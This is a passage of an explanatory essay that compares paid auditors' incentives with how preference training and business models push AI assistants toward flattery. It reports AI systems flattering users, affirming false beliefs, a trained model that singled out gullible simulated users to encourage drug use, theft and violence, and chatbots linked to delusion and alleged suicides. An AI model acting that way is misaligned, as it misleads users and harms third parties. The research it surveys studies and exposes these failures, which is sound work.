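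Auditors had to volunteer for the new system, but the arrival of more honest firms can't explain the result. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports on treatment plants with its reports on control plants. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant, while the difference across all auditors was 15 points. A smaller comparison, which used back-checks to allow for differences in the plants' real pollution, gave a less certain result in the same direction.

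This comparison also makes other explanations unlikely. If auditors had become more careful because they were earning more or knew that researchers were studying them, their reports on control plants should have improved too. The auditors were evidently able to report accurately all along, and did so much more often when the plant could not choose or dismiss them and someone might check their work.

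### Did the plants pollute less?

Honest reports help the people living near a plant only if somebody acts on them. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was about 203 milligrams per litre for organic waste in water that received no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, so a fall of that size would not bring it down to the legal limit of 30.

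The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and was mainly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants were probably responding to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest audit.

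A few extreme readings at control plants account for much of the average difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. Even so, the size of the fall in pollution is much less certain than the improvement in auditors' reports.

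Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The cost estimate excludes some of what plants spent on cutting pollution, so the true net benefit is probably smaller.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and still invented their readings. Without random assignment, plants would still have looked for lenient auditors, and back-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent.

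Accuracy pay started a year later than the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling during the first year, but when accuracy pay began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. The bonuses probably made auditors more honest, but all auditors in the new system started getting them at the same time, so something else that changed that season could also be responsible.

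Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the change. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more.

The package also might not cure the unconscious bias that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe. An auditor who invents a smoke reading knows what he is doing, and a back-check can catch him a few days later. In a financial audit, two honest accountants might disagree about what an untraded asset is worth, so a second opinion wouldn't clearly show that the first was flattering. Random assignment might still help, because an auditor who can't lose the client has less reason to adopt its view. But in Moore and colleagues' experiment with buyers and sellers, even advisers with nothing to gain took their client's side. Financial auditors also need time to learn a company's books,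 so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in financial auditing might have to last longer than a year.

The experiment took place in one Indian state, where the regulator was already willing to shut down the worst polluters. More accurate audits would probably have had less effect under a regulator that ignored them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

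### After the experiment

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the package on 23 January 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the new guidelines required auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be checked for accuracy. 3ie doesn't mention a central pool or pay tied to accuracy. If plants still pay their auditors directly, they may be able to press for a favourable report by delaying or reducing the fee.

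India now has national rules with some of the same features. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued its Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random, forbid them to have a financial interest in the projects they audit, and let the government bar those who falsify data. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

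However, the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and they require an agency to monitor auditors' performance but not to repeat their measurements. They also list audits assigned by the project's own developer among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility. A developer that can choose its auditor for some audits, or control the fee, can still reward a lenient one, so much will depend on the guidelines.

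## Who pays, who judges and who is harmed when the adviser is an AI assistant?

An auditor learns from winning and losing business which opinions keep clients. An AI assistant picks up many of its habits from labellers during preference training, before any customer uses it, and those labellers may never pay for it. It is therefore harder to identify who judges an assistant's advice than who judges an audit.

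### How a small preference becomes a habit

In preference training, the developer uses labellers' choices to train a reward model that scores replies. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. If *d* is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, the chance that a labeller prefers A is

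1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. It gives 50 per cent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he left his sister out of a family holiday after a quarrel, and asks whether he was right. The assistant could reply that he was right to put himself first (reply A) or that his sister seems to have had a point (reply B). If 60 per cent of labellers prefer A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40, or about 0.41.

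The formula doesn't include the sister's loss, so the gap is 0.41 whether she shrugs off the insult or never speaks to her brother again. Her loss affects training only if labellers consider it when they choose. If enough of them did that only 45 per cent preferred A, the gap would be −0.20, and training would push the assistant towards candour.

Training can magnify even a gap as small as 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of training on these scores. It multiplies the chance of each reply by *e*^(*β* × score), then rescales the chances to add up to 100 per cent. *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. In the example, each extra unit of *β* multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5. The results below assume that the assistant flattered the man 30 per cent of the time before this training.

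| Strength of training (*β*) | Flattering replies afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

So a 60 to 40 split among labellers can produce an assistant that flatters almost every time. Real training is messier, because reward models make mistakes and developers pursue many goals at once. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. An assistant that began by flattering one time in 1,000 would still do so less than one time in 100 at a *β* of 5.

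Labellers can also remove crude flattery and leave the subtle kind. If nine of ten flattering replies each beat the honest reply 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so gushing that only 2 per cent of labellers choose it, the ten together score slightly worse on average than the honest one. Very light training would therefore reduce flattery a little, but heavier training would remove the gushing reply and make the other nine more common. Shapira and his co-authors prove more generally that a few high-scoring replies can reverse the direction of change that the averages suggest.

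### Five ways to get advice from an assistant

Labellers have a say in all of the arrangements below. The table shows who fills the other roles once the assistant is in use.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides whether to keep using it | Who acts on the advice | Who may bear the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | The user | The user | The user | The user and people the user deals with |
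| Free user, no advertisements | The developer, from its other income | The user | The user | The user and people the user deals with |
| Free user shown advertisements | Advertisers | The user | The user | The user and people the user deals with |
| Employee whose company pays | The employer | The employer, influenced by its staff | The employee | The employer, its customers and people the employee deals with |
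| Customer using a business's chatbot | The business | The business | The customer | The customer and people the customer deals with |

A subscriber who asks an AI assistant whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant pays for the advice, judges it and loses the money if the advice is bad, like a company that hires a flattering consultant. If she then asks whether she was right to shout at a colleague, a flattering answer can harm the colleague, who is an outsider. A garage customer is in a similar position when he wants an accurate brake check but hopes to pass an emissions test whatever the car emits. The subscriber pays for the same assistant both times, so who bears the harm depends on what she asks, and can't be worked out just from who pays.

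Free users pay no money, but the developer still wants to keep them because they may subscribe later or look at advertisements. As far as flattery is concerned, they are in nearly the same position as subscribers. An advertiser probably doesn't care whether the assistant praises a user's poem, as long as the user sees the advertisement and might buy something.

When the employer pays for the assistant, the interests of the employee who uses it can differ from the firm's, as a manager's can from the shareholders'. A salesman who asks an assistant to check his forecast may enjoy hearing that it looks solid and tell his boss that the tool is excellent, but if the forecast is too high, the company pays for the unsold stock.

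A business's own chatbot comes closest to an issuer-paid rating. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that an expensive mattress is just right for his bad back, which is what he hoped to hear. The shop pays for the chatbot and gains from the sale, and the customer has no say in whether the shop keeps using the chatbot. But he can return the mattress or shop elsewhere next time, so the shop has more reason to worry about his loss than a borrower has to worry about its investors' losses.

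### Where the money comes from

ChatGPT now has users in at least four of these arrangements. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a trial that began in the United States in February and shows ads to adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the business and education plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

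The trial grew quickly. By the end of August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI also earned money from subscriptions, sales to businesses and fees from software developers. In October, its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and advertisements in 89 countries.

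Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that its assistant, Claude, carries no advertisements and that the company earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that since 9 October free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, while stronger models require a paid plan. The results Google's parent company published that month don't mention advertising in the app.

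OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. That addresses the danger that the assistant might favour an advertiser's product, but it doesn't remove the reason to please the user. OpenAI also says it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you", and a user who wants support in a quarrel may find support very helpful.

A bond rating agency needs a different group's approval when investors replace issuers as its payers. Replacing subscriptions with advertisements changes much less for an AI developer, which still needs the same person to come back. The switch may make some difference, since a subscriber who gets her answer in two minutes and logs off is profitable, while a user who sees advertisements is worth more the longer she stays. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based prices and user-retention targets both reward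 continued conversation, even when the user would be better off with less.

Outsiders can't tell how strong this incentive is without the companies' own data. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for developers by three former US consumer-protection officials, asks whether any company has compared flattering and plainer versions of its assistant to see which kept more users or sold more subscriptions. It also asks how companies separate accuracy from user satisfaction in training.

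### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta trained on users' reactions. The researchers used the heart symbol, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They chose hearts partly because these were associated with users continuing to use the chatbot. When the share of a new user's messages that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher.

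They trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn a heart, and combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on hired annotators' judgements. They then tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received |
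|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Safety scores fell in both new versions. Helpfulness scores also fell, though only slightly in the moderate version. When the training put too much weight on earning hearts, the assistant began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

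A cheerful tone isn't flattery in itself, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the assistant agreed with users more when they were wrong. But they noticed that the heart-predicting model gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely like being refused. Some refusals are meant to protect somebody else, such as the target of a threatening letter. Removing the unsafe examples from the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety scores to counteract the problem.

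Like Meta, OpenAI has had trouble with feedback of this kind. In 2025 it withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

### Does approval reward flattery?

In the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic found that five assistants of the time gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. To see whether labellers had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of labellers' choices and had a language model compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply labellers had preferred. However, labellers also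 favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake above a correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no reasons, while each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

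Human labellers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they didn't choose it, they were probably fooled rather than flattered, because the mistaken beliefs weren't their own and they couldn't look anything up. Training on their choices would still produce an assistant that tells mistaken users they are right.

Only some kinds of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 to score higher on its reward model. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so preference training can't have been the only cause.

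In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. Theft and violence would harm people other than the user, and those people don't rate the advice.

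Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the fault hard to spot in ordinary testing. But the researchers had programmed these users to approve of bad advice and written clues to their gullibility into their background descriptions. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how such ratings affect a model in training, but it provides no evidence of how common they are.

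More recently, Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score flattery above correction. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the remaining majority.

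### It depends on who is asked

Researchers at Meta have since questioned whether labellers like flattery much at all. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three large sets of human choices, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. Each margin below is how often people preferred the reply that agreed more with the claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

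| Dataset | Who chose | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, choosing as if the requests were their own | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

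The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. That counts against the idea that labellers simply like being agreed with. But the right-hand column is worrying for people outside the conversation. Moral and interpersonal claims are the most likely to concern somebody else, like the man's account of his sister. On those claims, website users often preferred the reply that wrongly took the user's side, while the annotators in five countries slightly preferred the reply that didn't.

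Shapira and colleagues had similarly conjectured that sycophancy would be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake in a reply. The Meta comparison fits this conjecture but doesn't prove it, since the three datasets also differ in their prompts, their models and the instructions people received. If the conjecture is right, a developer that replaces hired labellers' ratings with those of its own users moves closer to a system in which borrowers rate their own bonds.

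### Judges other than the user

All this may overstate the user's power. Developers tell hired labellers what to look for, and can tell them to think about people who aren't present. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, ask their models to consider harm to third parties as well as the user's wishes. In Meta's experiment, even the aggressive version gave hearts less than a quarter of the total weight. An assistant therefore has several judges, just as a rating agency has to satisfy investors as well as the borrower.

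Anderson and colleagues write that under today's training objective the effects on other people "remain mostly invisible". That seems right about users' ratings, but it goes too far as a description of everything developers do.

Developers' choices also appear to make a big difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. The best model gave it in 0.18 per cent of replies and the worst in 47.88 per cent. Models released since then may do better. Most of the 14 probably went through some form of preference training, so the wide gap suggests that such training doesn't have to lead to flattery.

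Even so, the models tended to give people what they seemed to want. On average they wrongly agreed with 34 per cent of messages from users who signalled that they weren't open to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who were open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model.

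It is less clear that the extra judges are testing for the right thing. Meta trained its safety reward model on prompts written with harmful intent, such as requests for help with a crime. A man who asks whether he treated his sister fairly has no such intent, and a warm reply saying he did would probably pass. Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety training to their experiment did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's results on safety tests.

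Written grading criteria can also encourage flattery by accident. Many developers now use AI models instead of some human labellers to grade replies against such criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write criteria for 20 pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and on a reversed set that favoured the opposite value.

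All 20 values produced more undeserved agreement than their opposites, by about 3 percentage points on average (39.9 against 36.9 per cent). The effect is small, and the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random increased undeserved agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Instructing graders to consider absent people could reduce undeserved agreement by as much as these 20 values increased it, but developers would have to test that.

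Rating agencies also differ from AI assistants in what outsiders can see. Investors read the rating, and if enough of them distrust it, an inflated grade is worth nothing to the borrower. The sister never sees her brother's conversation with the assistant, and her distrust of chatbots wouldn't make the reply any less useful to him, because he wanted it for himself.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that human flattery often happens in meetings or at social gatherings, where bystanders can ridicule it, while usually only the user sees an assistant's flattery. A friend who heard the man's story over dinner might have asked what his sister thought. The developer may have logs of the conversation, but they contain only his side of the quarrel.

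## Do users harmed by a flattering assistant notice and turn away?

Users who follow flattering advice from an AI assistant often bear much of the loss themselves, like a company that overpays for a rival on a consultant's advice. If they notice, they can complain, cancel their subscriptions or switch to another assistant, which gives the developer a commercial reason to make its product more candid. OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to a test of this in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily.

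### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In the first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the training. OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

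OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported extravagant compliments from the chatbot. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy*, people on Reddit shared accounts of it cheering on users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it gushes. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before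 each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That is very fast compared with the decades a saver might need to detect a bad financial adviser. But users' own losses probably didn't cause it. Neither account mentions cancelled subscriptions, and many of the people who complained were probably annoyed rather than harmed. The users in the trial had liked the same model. People probably enjoy a single compliment, but realize it is worthless when they see a Reddit thread full of similar ones.

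The flattery was also unusually crude. A smaller increase in undeserved agreement would have passed the same tests, and users might have found nothing funny or alarming enough to post.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time customers did cancel their subscriptions, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the company restored the old model for paying users within days. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of the things they liked in GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

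The clearest case of customers punishing OpenAI came when it removed GPT-4o, a model known for being agreeable. This doesn't establish that they were paying for flattery, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update and they were asking for a different version of the model. Some Reddit users, however, thought that later versions were still far too agreeable.

They also had other reasons to be angry. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. About 13 per cent showed that the writer depended on the model for work, for example because he had spent months learning to prompt it, and about 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more discussed OpenAI's response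 and whether the company could be trusted. Neither result shows how many people wanted undeserved praise, because someone can miss a warm tone or a tool that fitted his work and still want to be told when he is wrong.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand because free users couldn't choose it, and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is still a very large number of people. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast shortly before the retirement, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

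The protest also affected later models. OpenAI said that users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust the model's enthusiasm. Customers can clearly change how an assistant behaves. Their complaints pushed OpenAI towards candour in April and towards warmth from August, though warmth may or may not bring flattery with it.

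### How users spot flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied what people do when they suspect an assistant of flattering them (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*). They searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

Flattery was easiest to spot in the wording, such as when an answer opened by calling a routine question brilliant. Other users relied on what they already knew. One who used ChatGPT to plan a startup gave it deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported all of them. Some people asked a rival assistant the same question or looked it up in a book. Others asked the question twice, slanting it differently each time, and saw the answer change to suit them.

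All these checks except the one on wording take effort, and most need an independent source of truth. The startup founder could catch the flattery because he knew his test ideas were bad. He could not have used that method on his real idea, which he was asking about because he didn't know whether it was good.

Many users who spotted flattery wrote custom instructions telling the model to challenge them, a subject that came up in about 8 per cent of the discussions. Some learned to skip the compliments, and others switched to a rival such as Grok or stopped asking for personal advice. But positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour were about as common as serious concerns, with the former appearing in roughly 10 per cent of discussions and the latter in roughly 9.5 per cent. Noshin and colleagues estimated these shares by counting words from fixed lists, so they are rough. Many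 of the people who welcomed affirmation were dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation, and some said it had saved their lives.

Discovering the flattery late can do a user serious harm. One user had been sure that his project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. When he realised that the praise meant nothing, he lost all motivation and gave up. He wrote that he could no longer tell what was real.

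The study can't support the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, although *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites it for that claim. The Reddit posts are good evidence of how some users detect flattery, but they can't show what share of users do, because people who never notice it don't start threads about it.

People can recognise strong flattery. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than mild ones, with a gap of 2.32 standard deviations. The ratings differed much more on uncritical agreement and fawning than on how excited the chatbot seemed. But the researchers built the two kinds of chatbot to contrast, and commercial assistants are usually somewhere in between.

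Users may recognise flattery and still like it. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that users preferred the agreeable models.

Flattery may also make people less likely to look for a problem, because a user who leaves a conversation feeling cleverer than average has little reason to suspect that it harmed her. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves compared with others. It describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans each had a short discussion about gun control with GPT-4o, and the researchers told one group's chatbot to validate and affirm whatever the person thought. Later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and added Claude and Gemini.

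### How a careful reasoner can be misled

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether a sufficiently careful user would be safe from a flattering chatbot. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

She wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the model the claim is true, but she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. Each round of conversation goes as follows.

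1. She voices an opinion. If she is 80 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 80 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A flattering one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent it.
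4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

With these settings, each reply multiplies the odds she gives to the side it supports by 1.5. She becomes 99 per cent confident in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens to fewer than 1 user in 100, because most of the evidence is against the falsehood.

A flattering chatbot changes the odds as her opinion changes. The figures below use the same settings and assume the chatbot flatters in every reply.

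| Her confidence in the falsehood | Chance that an impartial chatbot's next reply supports it | Flatterer limited to true facts | Flatterer that can invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 54% | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 62% | 95% |

The third column shows why a rule against false statements isn't enough. When she voices the false belief, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, and the chatbot then picks one that does. Once her confidence in the false belief passes about 71 per cent, the next reply is more likely than not to strengthen it, even though the reply is true. A few misleading facts early on can take her past that point. The chatbot isn't trying to deceive her, and if she had leaned towards the truth at the start, it would have strengthened that belief instead.

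Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. When the chatbot flattered in every reply and could invent facts, half of the users became 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. Flattery in even one reply out of ten raised this share above that for an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts greatly reduced the share, but it still rose with the amount of flattery.

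The researchers then warned the user that the chatbot might flatter her and told her exactly how, but she had to work out how often from its replies. The warning also helped. If the chatbot flattered in most of its replies, she soon noticed and stopped trusting it. But when it flattered in 10 to 50 per cent of them, she was still more likely to end up deluded than with an impartial chatbot. In the model, a developer that cut flattery from 80 per cent of replies to 40 per cent would therefore make things worse for a warned user, because the remaining flattery would be harder to detect.

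Combining the warning with the facts-only rule didn't solve the problem either. A warned user was more vulnerable to a flatterer that stuck to the facts than to one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen truths leave fewer signs of bias.

The results can't predict how many real people will be misled. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. They call the ideal user an upper limit on how well humans could resist. That is right about reasoning, but the simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Real people can ask a doctor, read a newspaper or lose interest and end the chat, and any of these might interrupt the spiral. The model therefore applies best to people who have stopped listening to anyone else.

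### Delusion and suicide

Chandra and colleagues describe two such people, whose cases the New York Times had reported. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on.

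By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of this kind, and press reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths. The count doesn't show how common the problem is, and many cases probably never reach a reporter or a support group. The reported links don't prove that chatbots caused the harm, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill.

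Many of the most serious claims are now in court. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). Another parent alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself.

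Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent.

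All of these are allegations. California courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, and KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The closest thing to an established fact is OpenAI's admission that its April 2025 update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company hadn't intended. That admission covers one version of the model over a few days and doesn't show that flattery caused any particular death. Some of the claims, such as those about dangerous medical advice, may involve faults other than flattery.

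### Which harms customers can correct

Users should find it easiest to notice harmful flattery and switch assistants when they are programming. A user who is told that his broken code is perfect can run it and see it crash within a minute. He bears the loss, can see what caused it, and can easily move to a rival assistant. An AI developer that sells to programmers should therefore lose business quickly if its model approves broken code. This is an inference from how programmers work, and it has limits. Code can run correctly today and still have a security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain next year, so praise for the design is nearly as hard to check as praise for a takeover. Beginners may also blame themselves when something fails. Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Bo and others in which sycophantic models misled novices in problem-solving tasks.

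Customers can also deal with gushing compliments, which are immediately obvious and annoying. But a developer can respond by removing the compliments while leaving the assistant just as ready to agree with users. Users would then lose the easiest sign of flattery to spot.

Bad advice about a business or a marriage is much harder for customers to correct, for the same reasons that bad investment advice is. Some users, like the man who abandoned his project, will find out that the advice was bad, but only after it has harmed them.

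With delusion, the harm itself stops the user from noticing. In the arithmetic of payers and advisers, a larger loss made the payer more likely to leave, but a deluded user becomes less likely to trace the loss to the advice as the loss grows. A man who believes that only the chatbot understands him is a loyal customer. His family are the most likely to see what is happening, but they can't cancel because they aren't the subscribers.

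## What harm does a flattering assistant do to people outside the conversation?

When an assistant tells a man that he was right to leave his sister out of a family holiday, she may wait a long time for an apology. She can't rate the reply or cancel his subscription, and she will probably never learn that he asked. To measure how flattery harms people like her, researchers would have to follow both sides of many real quarrels. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured how often assistants take the user's side and how this affects the user's willingness to make amends, but they did not measure the effects on the other person.

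### How often assistants take the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of messages between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models.

| Messages | Number | How often people affirmed the user | How often the models did, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
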